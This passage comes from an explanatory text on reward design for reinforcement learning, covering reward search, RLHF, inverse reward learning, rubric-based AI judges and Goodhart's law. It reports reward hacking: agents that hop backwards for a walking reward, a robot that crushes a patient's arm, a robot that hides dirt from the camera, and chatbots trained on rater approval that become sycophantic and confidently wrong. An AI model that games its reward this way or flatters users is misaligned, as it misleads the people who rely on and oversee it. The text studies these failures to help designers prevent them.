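Suppose a reward function gives 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked. A person would probably rather stay parked. The two rankings of these four options would then agree on five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Potential-based shaping does not change the coefficient if the trajectories in each pair have the same starting conditions, because it shifts both returns equally.

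In one study, 11 practitioners repeatedly chose between two rewards for Hungry Thirsty. Without the coefficient, 65% of their choices were the reward that trained better agents, compared with 93% when they had it. However, Muslimani and colleagues generated the "expert" ranking from the task's fitness measure, so it contained none of the mistakes a person might make.

The coefficient also gives every disagreement equal weight. Twelve trajectories form 66 pairs, so a reward that misorders one pair scores 0.97, even if it ranks a crash above staying parked. The designer still needs to check the important pairs individually.

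The number of comparisons needed is also unclear. In Hungry Thirsty, 12 trajectories gave similar results to 1,200. But *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) reports that, in a racing game, the coefficient did not reliably predict which rewards would succeed until the researchers had collected enough preferences. Their main experiments gathered ten preferences per round for at most four rounds, which was probably too few for the coefficient to help much.

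In a harder test from *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked another 11 practitioners to write eight reward weights from scratch for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to touch down on a pad. All of them could see the returns for pairs of recorded landings, and six could also see the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because the groups were so small. Those six also reported a workload about 30% lower, but they still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

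## Choosing a fitness measure and searching for a reward automatically

A computer can take over the trial and error of reward design if it has a fitness measure for comparing trained agents. This measure scores the trained agent rather than each of its actions. Agents don't have to learn from the fitness score directly, so it can simply record success or failure. It can also be slow or require a lot of computation, because it is needed only once per agent. A search that trains 40 agents for a million steps each calculates 40 million rewards but only 40 fitness scores.

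### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave this search a precise form. Let R be a candidate reward, A(R) the agent that results from training on R, and F the designer's fitness measure. The best reward is the one that maximises expected fitness:

R* = argmax E[F(A(R))]

The expectation averages over randomness in training and over the environments the agent may face. In the original version, F scores everything the agent does in its lifetime, including its early mistakes. Later work usually scores only the trained policy.

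One candidate for R is the fitness itself, and it might seem impossible to beat. Singh and colleagues tested this in the original version of Hungry Thirsty, where fitness counts the steps without hunger and a thirsty agent cannot eat. They tried 3,240 rewards and gave every agent a lifetime of 75,000 steps. The best reward was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
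| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The obvious reward, a positive number for not being hungry and zero otherwise, did very poorly. This is probably because the learning algorithm starts with an estimate near zero for every action. If a useless action earns zero, its estimate hardly changes and the agent has little reason to try something else. A small negative reward lowers the estimate below those of untried actions, so the agent explores.

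Every reward that beat the best one based on hunger alone also gave a hungry agent less reward when it was thirsty. The most successful penalty for thirst was 0.04, with a hungry agent receiving −0.05 when thirsty and −0.01 when not, and only penalties close to this helped. When the reward for not being thirsty was too large, agents drank so much that they seldom ate.

An agent that could work out the best policy immediately would gain nothing from a penalty for thirst. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue that a well-chosen reward helps because real agents have limited abilities. The best reward therefore depends on the learner as well as the task. Booth and colleagues point out that automated methods usually find a reward and then tune the rest of the learner around it, and suggest that searching for both together may work better.

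A second experiment shows how indirect a useful reward can be. The agent had two boxes and could eat only by opening a closed box and taking the food on the next step. In one condition, the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps, so no behaviour could raise fitness then. The best of 54,000 rewards penalised a half-open box slightly less than a closed one. Agents trained on it practised opening boxes while there was nothing to eat, so they already knew how when the food appeared. Agents with a reward based only on fitness still had to learn to open boxes for food.

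### Deceptive fitness and novelty search

Searching by fitness works badly when higher scores lead the search to a dead end. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call such a fitness measure deceptive and compare it to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone tries to pull their fingers out. They can escape by pushing their fingers together, which looks like a step backwards.

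Researchers evolved neural networks to steer a robot through a maze, with fitness based on how close the robot was to the goal when time ran out. Some dead ends led close to the goal, while the real route first led away from it. Selecting for closeness to the goal therefore fills the population with networks that steer the robot into those dead ends.

Their alternative, novelty search, selects robots that end up somewhere new. The novelty of a behaviour x is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours, μ₁ to μₖ, in the current population and an archive of earlier discoveries:

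ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

In the maze, a robot's behaviour is the point where it stops, and dist is the squared distance between two such points. If k is 3, a robot that stops 1, 2 and 3 units from its three nearest neighbours scores (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.7. One that stops 10, 11 and 12 units away scores about 122. The formula does not include the goal, which the program uses only to end the search when a robot reaches it.

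| Maze | Novelty search | Search by fitness | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not tested |

In the hard maze, selecting robots by fitness worked no better than selecting them at random. Even in the medium maze, where fitness search and novelty search both always succeeded, fitness search tested about three times as many robots before it found a solution.

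Novelty search lost nearly all of its advantage when Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls of the maze. A robot could then wander into empty space and stop somewhere new each time without learning to follow a corridor. Novelty search needs a world that limits how many pointless behaviours are possible. Image classification has no such limit, because a program can mislabel a set of pictures in countless new ways.

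The designer also has to decide which differences in behaviour count as new. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs, because robots in different corridors looked identical. Recording 200 points along each robot's path, however, did not significantly harm performance.

Novelty search also does not refine a solution once it has found one. On a simulated two-legged robot, it evolved gaits that covered 4.0 metres on average, compared with 2.9 for a search that rewarded distance walked. But a designer who wants the fastest possible gait would need to select for fitness again at some point. Lehman and Stanley cite a later maze experiment in which novelty alone found solutions fastest, while novelty combined with fitness found more exact ones.

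### Language models that write rewards

Early reward searches either tried every combination of a few numbers or adjusted the weights in a template. Language models can write the whole formula as code. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, set up a loop that most later systems have followed:

1. A language model, in this case GPT-4, receives a description of the task and the simulator's code, without any existing reward. It writes 16 candidate rewards.
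2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains an agent on each candidate that runs.
3. The fitness measure F scores the trained agents, and the program keeps the reward that produced the best one.
4. The program summarises how F and each part of the winning reward changed during training.
5. The language model reads this summary and writes 16 revised versions of the winner.

Each task had five runs of five rounds, giving up to 400 candidates. The summary is included because F alone doesn't show what to change. If a robot hand keeps dropping a cube, for example, a breakdown might show that it collects nearly all the reward for touching the cube and none for turning it. Leaving out the breakdown lowered the average score by 28.6% on one group of tasks.

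Eureka's rewards beat those written by experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks, even though the training settings had been tuned for the experts' rewards. A few of its best rewards were negatively correlated with the experts' rewards. This fits Hungry Thirsty, where a good reward did not have to resemble the goal. Starting the search from an expert's reward gave better results than either the expert's reward or Eureka alone on every task where Ma and colleagues tried it. They suspect that people are good at choosing which quantities matter but worse at combining them.

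*Auto MC-Reward* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar system for Minecraft, where one task was to find diamonds underground. The reward for moving led the agent to walk back and forth, so the language model changed it to favour places the agent had not visited. The agent kept dying in lava, so the model added a penalty for having lava in view. The agent then stared at the floor or ceiling, which kept lava out of view but also stopped it from exploring. After the model restricted how far the agent could look up or down, the agent learned to turn aside from lava and continue searching.

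These loopholes were discovered because an agent that paces back and forth or stares at the ceiling finds few diamonds. An outer search can correct errors in R that lower F, but it can't correct errors in F itself.

Ma and colleagues acknowledged that the fitness measure "may not fully align with human intent". In one experiment, they replaced the automatic feedback with a person's written comments on how a simulated humanoid ran. The resulting agent ran a little more slowly but more steadily than the one from the original search. Twenty people who had not seen the system before compared videos of the two, and a large majority preferred the slower one.

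### Six methods under the same conditions

Researchers have since proposed many changes to the loop, but usually tested them on different tasks with different language models. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, introduces BIRD, a benchmark that runs such methods in a shared program. The paper compares six methods on up to 21 simulated robot tasks. Five trained 40 agents per search, and the sixth, CARD, trained four. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards.

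REvolve, which evolves several separate groups of rewards, performed best overall, though a method called RDA beat it on humanoid robots. The other methods performed similarly to one another. In RDA, a model that can interpret images looks at video frames of each agent and rates how well the agent did the task. This rating replaces the benchmark's score, which RDA never uses.

The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices on nine tasks, and only four clearly helped:

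- evaluating each agent at the point in training where it scored highest on its own reward
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- using task success as the fitness
- letting the language model see the last four turns of its work

Feedback on the separate parts of the reward, which had mattered a lot in Eureka, was not among the four. The two studies used different tasks and language models, and this one did not vary the language model, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear. A search through 24 combinations of fairly simple choices led to two new methods, which ranked first and second overall.

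The rewards did not become more like the benchmarks' own hand-written rewards as the search went on. The researchers measured this difference using a distance that ignores potential-based shaping. On one group of ten tasks, the average distance rose slightly over five rounds for all four methods they examined. A smaller distance also did not predict a better agent. A designer therefore can't judge a generated reward by how closely it resembles an expert's.

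### High scores and unnatural behaviour

Two of the researchers then watched 257 video clips of trained agents and rated how fully each agent had completed its task. For most clips they also rated naturalness, meaning how closely the behaviour matched what they expected. The table shows rank correlations between their ratings and the benchmark scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

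| Group of tasks | Clips | Completion | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (a robot arm moving objects) | 79 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies) | 41 | 0.57 | Not rated |
| Assistax (helping a patient) | 70 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 67 | 0.26 | Nearly all ratings at the minimum |

The low figures for Assistax and HumanoidBench probably have different causes. On Assistax, the raters' scores were higher than the benchmark's, often because the camera was too far away to show whether the tool was touching the patient, so the benchmark may have measured completion more accurately. On HumanoidBench, the raters' scores were much lower than the benchmark's, and the benchmark seems to be at fault.

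Its hand-written reference reward combines posture, forward speed and low effort. Of the 67 walking and crawling policies, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The clips show robots flailing their limbs. To test whether the learning algorithm was responsible, the researchers wrote two absurd policies by hand. One hopped along facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much as the trained agents. The reference reward does not distinguish walking from hopping backwards, so a better search would not solve this problem.

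In an Assistax task, a robot had to scratch a simulated patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward, but at one point it pressed the patient's arm with a force of more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The policy did poorly on Assistax's separate measure of what patients would prefer. The search did not use this measure, which could have ruled the policy out.

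The human study was small, and both raters were authors of the paper who knew its purpose, although they could not see which method had produced a clip. Their ratings of the few clips they shared had a correlation of 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness, so there may be no single standard of natural behaviour to aim for. Most successful agents did not look strange, since only 11 of the 75 clips with high completion ratings had low naturalness ratings. The hopping policy and the crushed arm are stronger evidence of flaws in the scores, because they do not depend on fine differences between two people's ratings.

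Replacing the benchmark with an AI judge creates another problem, because the judge guides the search less reliably as the agents improve. Claude Opus 5 was about as accurate as the human raters on poor policies. On high-scoring policies, its ratings differed from the benchmark by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with roughly 0.23 for the human raters.

### What the designer still has to specify

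Automating the search for a reward moves the specification problem from the reward to the fitness measure F. Suppose the designer of the cleaning robot uses the photograph at step 30 as F. A reward for picking up dirt produces the robot that keeps tipping out its bin, which scores 8, so the search rejects that reward. A penalty for visible dirt produces the robot that sweeps everything under the rug, which scores 10. A reward for the amount of dirt in the bin at the end produces a robot that collects the dirt and keeps it there, which also scores 10, so the search has no basis for choosing between these last two rewards.

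If the designer takes the photograph at step 5 to encourage speed, the search will wrongly choose the robot that hides units. By then that robot has hidden all ten and scores 10, while the honest robot has picked up only five and scores 5. Trying more rewards would not help and could turn up further ways to fool the camera, much as a long search finds errors in a simulator.

The change still helps the designer. A reward has to guide learning at every step, whereas F only has to rank finished agents, so the designer can concentrate on what counts as a good result. F can include checks that would be impractical during training, such as having a person lift the rug. For the scratching robot, F could score any policy that exceeds a safe force as zero, though somebody has to think of that limit first.

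The hand-written policies in the BIRD study suggest a quick test of F. Before running a search, the designer can write a few policies that plainly do the job badly, such as hopping backwards or hiding the dirt, and check that F gives them low scores.

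## Learning the objective from human judgements

For some goals, a designer cannot even write a fitness measure. People can recognise a backflip, but it is hard to define one in terms of the angles and speeds of a robot's joints. The designer can instead ask people to judge examples of behaviour, then fit a reward to their answers.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips in this way. Three processes ran at the same time:

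1. The robot practised, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted its policy to increase the reward predicted by a neural network, the reward model.
2. A program chose pairs of clips from this practice, each one or two seconds long. A person said which clip was better, that they were equally good, or that they could not compare them.
3. A training algorithm adjusted the reward model to fit the answers collected so far.

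After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and repeat. The researchers used comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently.

Let r(A) be the total reward that the model gives clip A. The model predicts people's choices with this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

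Chess ratings work similarly, in that the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Suppose r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 1. The predicted chance that a person prefers A is σ(1), or 0.73. If they choose A, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31, and training slightly widens the gap between the two rewards. If they choose B, the loss is 1.31, and training narrows the gap by more. If people choose A in 90% of such comparisons, the best-fitting gap is log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2.

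People sometimes press the wrong button even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers were random, which lowers the prediction from 0.73 to 0.71 and caps it at 0.95. This assumption also reduces the loss from one wrong answer on a pair with a gap of 10 from 10 to about 3.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results on Atari games were mixed. In the driving game Enduro, training on human feedback worked better than training on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. But the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

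The comparisons have to continue as the agent improves. When the researchers collected them only at the start of training, some agents playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so they played endless rallies.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so rewards of 102 and 101 fit the data as well as 2 and 1. This does no harm if every episode has the same length. But if episodes can end early, adding 1 to the reward at each step encourages the agent to prolong them, and subtracting 1 encourages it to finish quickly. Comparing clips of equal length cannot show how much to add or subtract per step, because any such change affects both clips' totals equally.

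In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what would remain unknown about the reward after unlimited comparisons. If people compare whole episodes, the data cannot show whether the reward includes potential-based shaping that gives every starting state the same potential, but such shaping does not change which policies are optimal. If people also compare fragments of every length, the data determine the reward for every transition that can occur in the environment.

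These results depend on people making mistakes in exactly the way the formula assumes. Someone who never made a mistake would reveal only that A is better than B and B is better than C. Rewards of 10, 9 and 0 fit that order, and so do 10, 1 and 0, but getting B for sure is better than a coin toss between A and C under the first set of rewards and worse under the second. Occasional mistakes reveal the size of the gaps, because people make more of them when two options are close.

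The percentages can also hide disagreement. If 60% of answers favour A, the raters may all be unsure, or 60% may firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B. The model fits a gap of 0.41 in both cases.

### From clips to chatbots

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies this method to language models. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. This is usually itself a language model, with a final layer that outputs a single number. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the chatbot to increase

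J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is the chatbot's answer, and π_ref is the chatbot before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from π_ref. The penalty keeps answers fairly similar to those people compared, and its weight, β, helps determine how hard training optimises the reward model.

### Mistakes that raters share

Random mistakes by raters slow learning but do not usually change which answer wins, whereas mistakes that raters share can. Suppose one answer is correct but cautious, and another is wrong but confident. If raters notice the error 40% of the time and otherwise choose the confident answer, the correct one wins only 40% of comparisons, and the reward model will score it 0.41 below the wrong one. More comparisons from the same raters would make that estimate more precise without correcting it. By contrast,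 raters who always noticed the error but pressed the wrong button 30% of the time would still produce the right order.

A policy trained on the faulty reward learns to sound convincing. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, say that training exploits features that consistently won raters' approval, such as an authoritative tone or neat formatting. Agreement is another such feature. A chatbot is sycophantic if it supports a user's opinion whether or not it is right. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, describe how sycophancy can reinforce itself as the user hears their own view repeated, becomes more confident in it and sees less evidence against it.

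Non-experts can be very poor judges of correctness, as ratings of summaries show. SummEval, a benchmark of machine-written summaries, has separate ratings from experts and crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. One of its criteria is consistency, or faithfulness to the facts in the original article. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. On consistency, the crowdworkers' agreement with the experts was −0.35, while that of the language model Gemma 3 was 0.65.

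The crowdworkers' most common score was 4 on every criterion, whereas the experts' varied from one criterion to another. The crowdworkers may have been giving a general impression rather than checking facts. The ratings do not show whether a confident style misled the crowdworkers, but a reward model fitted to these ratings would learn little about accuracy.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

People also reveal what they want by what they do. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program looks for a reward that would explain somebody's recorded actions. It needs an assumption about how well the person pursues their goals. A common choice is noisy rationality, under which people sometimes make mistakes but take better actions more often than worse ones.

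Real mistakes are often systematic. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A model of noisy rationality cannot represent that kind of mistake. A program that assumed the student overvalued short-term rewards might conclude that they enjoyed writing late into the night. It might then delete the draft so that they could enjoy writing it again.

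Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that observing more behaviour cannot solve this problem by itself. They describe a person as a reward R and a planner p, which contains all the person's skills and biases and turns the reward into a policy, p(R) = π. An observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation still knows only π. Any reward can explain π, because some planner ignores the reward and outputs π.

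In their example, Alice and Bob are playing poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, so they show their cards and the better hand wins the money. She may want the money and think Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think he has the tens because he seems so confident. These goals are opposites in this situation, but either one can explain why she called.

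The same ambiguity exists for any policy:

| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| Their actual goals | With ordinary human skills and biases |
| The exact opposite of those goals | In the same way, but with every goal reversed |
| Nothing | By following the observed policy regardless of any goal |
| To take exactly the actions they take | By picking the action with the highest immediate reward |

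Choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists often do, does not help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The explanations in the last two rows need little more than a description of the policy, so they are among the simplest. Reversing both the goals and the planner adds almost nothing to a program's length, so simplicity cannot distinguish the first row from the second either.

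The true explanation also has to describe people's biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture, but do not prove, that it is more complex than the explanations in the last two rows.

They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone cannot supply these. People must already share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally.

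### Assumptions that make inference possible

Shah and colleagues tested assumptions of this kind on simulated people moving around small grids. Some were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted. A neural network had to learn how each type planned and what its goals were. The researchers assumed that each type planned the same way on similar grids, and that its planning was close to optimal. To build in the second assumption, they first trained the network to imitate a rational planner.

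An agent that optimised the inferred rewards earned 86.4% of the maximum on average. Without the initial training on rational planning, it earned 2.6%. When known rewards for some of the grids replaced the assumption of near-optimal planning, it earned 89.5%.

The network was also an imperfect planner. It reached 88.5% when the demonstrators were perfectly rational, while an exact planner that assumed perfect rationality reached 98.1%. But the exact planner reached only 8.7% when the demonstrators' choices were noisy. A designer who knows how people make mistakes should therefore build that knowledge in, but a flexible model is safer when the designer does not know. The study did not involve real people, whose biases may vary more from task to task.

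Experiments on the user can sometimes provide the missing information. Biechy and colleagues consider someone who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results. Suppose half the meals at a restaurant are good, but a customer remembers 40% of the bad ones as good. This customer will behave exactly like an unbiased customer whose meals there are good 70% of the time. The researchers prove that no amount of watching their choices can distinguish the two customers.

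A different test can detect confirmation bias, in which people discount evidence against what they already believe. The system gives the user a run of bad results from one option. An unbiased user gives up on that option, while a user who is already confident and strongly biased keeps choosing it. The test can fail for biases that do not depend on the user's beliefs, and a designer would need a good reason to give people bad results on purpose.

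Inferred rewards may also fail in a new environment. Suppose a lift takes a person to the library or the canteen with equal probability, and they keep using it. Rewards of 10 for the library and 0 for the canteen explain this as well as rewards of 5 for each. If the lift in another building goes only to the canteen, the person gains nothing by taking it under the first set of rewards but gains 5 under the second. Skalse and colleagues proved that this kind of ambiguity can leave the learned reward almost completely unconstrained wherever the new environment behaves differently.

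### Treating a written reward as evidence

A reward that somebody has written is also evidence of what they want. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, have an agent ask which true objectives would have led a sensible designer to write that reward for the situations they had in mind. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it produces good behaviour in the training environment:

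P(r̂ | r*) ∝ exp(β × the expected true return of an agent trained on r̂)

The weight β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The agent starts with a range of possible true objectives and uses this formula to work out how likely each one is.

In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The training maps contain no lava, so she does not think to mention it. A robot that takes her reward literally may drive straight through any lava it meets. A reward with a large penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on the training maps, so Alice's reward gives no information about lava, and the robot should remain uncertain about it.

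Being uncertain about the reward for lava is not enough to make the robot avoid it. If the robot considers rewards of −1, 0 and +1 equally likely and plans with their average, 0, it will still drive through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot assume the lowest plausible reward, −1, so it goes around.

In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot using this method reliably avoided lava when it had a sensor reading for each type of ground. The method worked less well when Alice's reward depended on a program that classified the ground as dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to work out both how the raw sensor readings related to her reward and how uncertain to be about it. The robot also avoids things its designer did not foresee even when they are valuable, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up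 questions will be important.

Inverse reward design relies on the designer having seen how the reward works in training. For the cleaning robot that tipped out its bin to pick up more dirt, rewarding pickups and rewarding a clean floor lead to the same behaviour in ten-step episodes, so an agent using the method would consider both objectives plausible. But if the designer had named 30-step episodes as the training environment without watching any, the agent would take the reward as evidence that the designer approved of tipping out the bin.

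### Rubrics and AI judges

Human judgements are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use language models as judges. They often give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which the reward is the total weight of the criteria an answer meets divided by the total weight of all criteria. Suppose a rubric for medical advice gives 5 points for recommending urgent care, 3 for naming the likely cause and 2 for asking about current medicines. An answer that does only the first and last scores 7/10. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that a task with one checkable answer is the special case of a rubric with a single criterion.

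Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can reward bad answers if the rubric leaves something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a model before and after training on medical rubrics. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained version on 85.8% of prompts, but the same kinds of judge preferred the earlier version on 78.4% when they assessed the answers without a rubric. Training with rubrics that mostly list things to include can lead a model to add material at the expense of accuracy, relevance and brevity.

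*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar problem in medical consultations. Training raised the score for covering the required content by five points but lowered the score for appropriateness by 28 points, to less than half its original level. Language models judged the answers in both studies, so the results show that the scores conflict but not which answers doctors would prefer.

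*BenGER* (2026) compared a model judge with human reviewers on German legal problems. The judge's average score was within 0.01 points of the reviewers' average, and the reviewers typically differed by 23.9 points on the same solution. But the judge's correlation with the reviewers on whether the result was correct was lower for solutions written by language models (0.62) than for those written by people (0.76). The lower correlation is a problem for training, where the judge scores only answers written by a model.

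A judge's agreement with humans also depends on which humans the researchers ask. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) found that one judge's correlation with the SummEval ratings was 0.55 for the experts and 0.04 for the crowdworkers. Using a judge 64 times larger did not close the gap. A panel of three experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did, so the low correlation is probably due more to the crowdworkers than to the judge.

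Agreement among several judges is weak evidence that they are right. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), 26 language models and three human examiners graded answers to Thai bar exam questions. They agreed well where the rules specified how to grade. Where the rules did not, the examiners split between two reasonable interpretations, but the models overwhelmingly chose the one that most of the examiners favoured. Someone who saw only the models' scores would not know that the examiners disagreed.

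*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics without using human ratings made model judges agree more with one another but not with people. Before training on a judge's scores, a designer should therefore compare them with experts' scores on answers written by the model that will be trained. The designer should also keep each expert's ratings separate so that disagreements between experts remain visible.

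## Deciding how hard to optimise an imperfect measure

Learned and hand-written rewards are most accurate for behaviour similar to what their designers or raters have already seen. The kind of errors in the reward determines how far a search can safely move away from that behaviour.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its connection with the goal.

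| Variant | Why the proxy stops tracking the goal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses lucky errors | A basketball team picks players by height alone |
| Extremal | The highest scores occur where the usual relationship no longer holds | A wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design limit |
| Causal | Acting on the proxy changes its relationship with the goal | A teacher raises marks by altering them |
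| Adversarial | Someone with different aims exploits the proxy | People breed cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones |

The basketball example comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019). The cobra story, set in colonial India, may not be true. Several variants often occur together.

Regressional errors affect every inexact measure but are the easiest to handle, because a designer can expect the top scorer to be somewhat worse than its score. Extremal errors are harder to anticipate, because a rule that fits ordinary cases, such as "longer answers are better", may fail only when a search starts producing very long answers.

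Causal errors can occur even when the designer understands the original relationship perfectly. Windy sites suit windmills, for example, but building many windmills on one site slows the wind. The cleaning robot that tips out its bin is another example of a causal error.

### The best of 1,000 options

For the simplest regressional case, suppose a designer has 1,000 options, each with a true value V drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The designer sees only a score, U = V + X, where the error X is independent of V and follows the same distribution.

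The variances of value and error add up to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24, so the top score averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Value and error have the same variance, so on average each contributes half of a high score, and the top scorer's value averages about 2.3.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general rule for normal distributions centred on zero:

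E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

If the designer could see the true values, the best option would average 3.24, so choosing by the imperfect score lowers the average by about 0.9. Searching harder still helps, because the expected value of the top scorer rises from 1.1 with ten options to 3.4 with a million. With errors like these, the designer should not trust the top score as an estimate of the option's true value, but has no reason to stop searching.

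### Heavy-tailed errors

The result changes if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose V is still standard normal, but the error is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number x with probability 1/x². Then one error in 100 is above 10, and one in 10,000 is above 100.

The top score among 1,000 options is now typically about 38. An option with a large score u has an expected value of roughly 3/u, so the top option's expected value is about 0.08, barely above the average of 0. At a score of 100, the expected value is about 0.03.

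This happens because a high score can come from value and error together or from error alone. In the normal case, a score of 4.6 is about 200 times as likely to come from a value and an error of 2.3 each as from a value of 0 and an error of 4.6, because two moderately unusual numbers are more common than one very unusual one. With the heavy-tailed error, a score of 38 is much more likely to come from error alone than from a value of 5 and an error of 33, because a value of 5 is extremely rare and an error of 38 is almost as common as one of 33. Nearly every top-scoring option therefore has an ordinary value and a huge error.

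Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove in general that when the error is independent of the value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected value of the options that reach a required score falls back to the average for all options as that score rises. If the error has a sufficiently light tail and the value has no upper limit, the expected value rises without limit instead. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that a power-law error with a thick enough tail makes the correlation between score and value negative among the top scorers.

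Limiting the score to a fixed range prevents these extreme errors, but it can also remove information. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses if its designer capped the reward.

Light-tailed errors are not enough if the error depends on the value. In another of their examples, options with values between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options have no error. Nearly all scores above 5 then come from these mediocre options, so the expected value of the top scorers cannot rise much above 1, however long the search continues.

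*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) describes a case in which the measure tends to have larger errors for worse options. Hard optimisation then drives the true value towards its minimum, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. A designer therefore needs to know which options have large errors as well as how common those errors are.

### Measured overoptimisation curves

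Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how the true score changes as optimisation gets stronger. Collecting enough human judgements would have been very expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold model's score.

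They optimised the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself. They measured optimisation pressure as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for ten answers and 5.9 for 1,000.

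The gold score starts at zero and follows a different curve for each method:

| Method | Gold score | Where it peaks | Where it returns to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d(α − βd) | d = α/(2β) | d = α/β |
| Reinforcement learning | d(α − β log d) | log d = α/β − 1 | log d = α/β |

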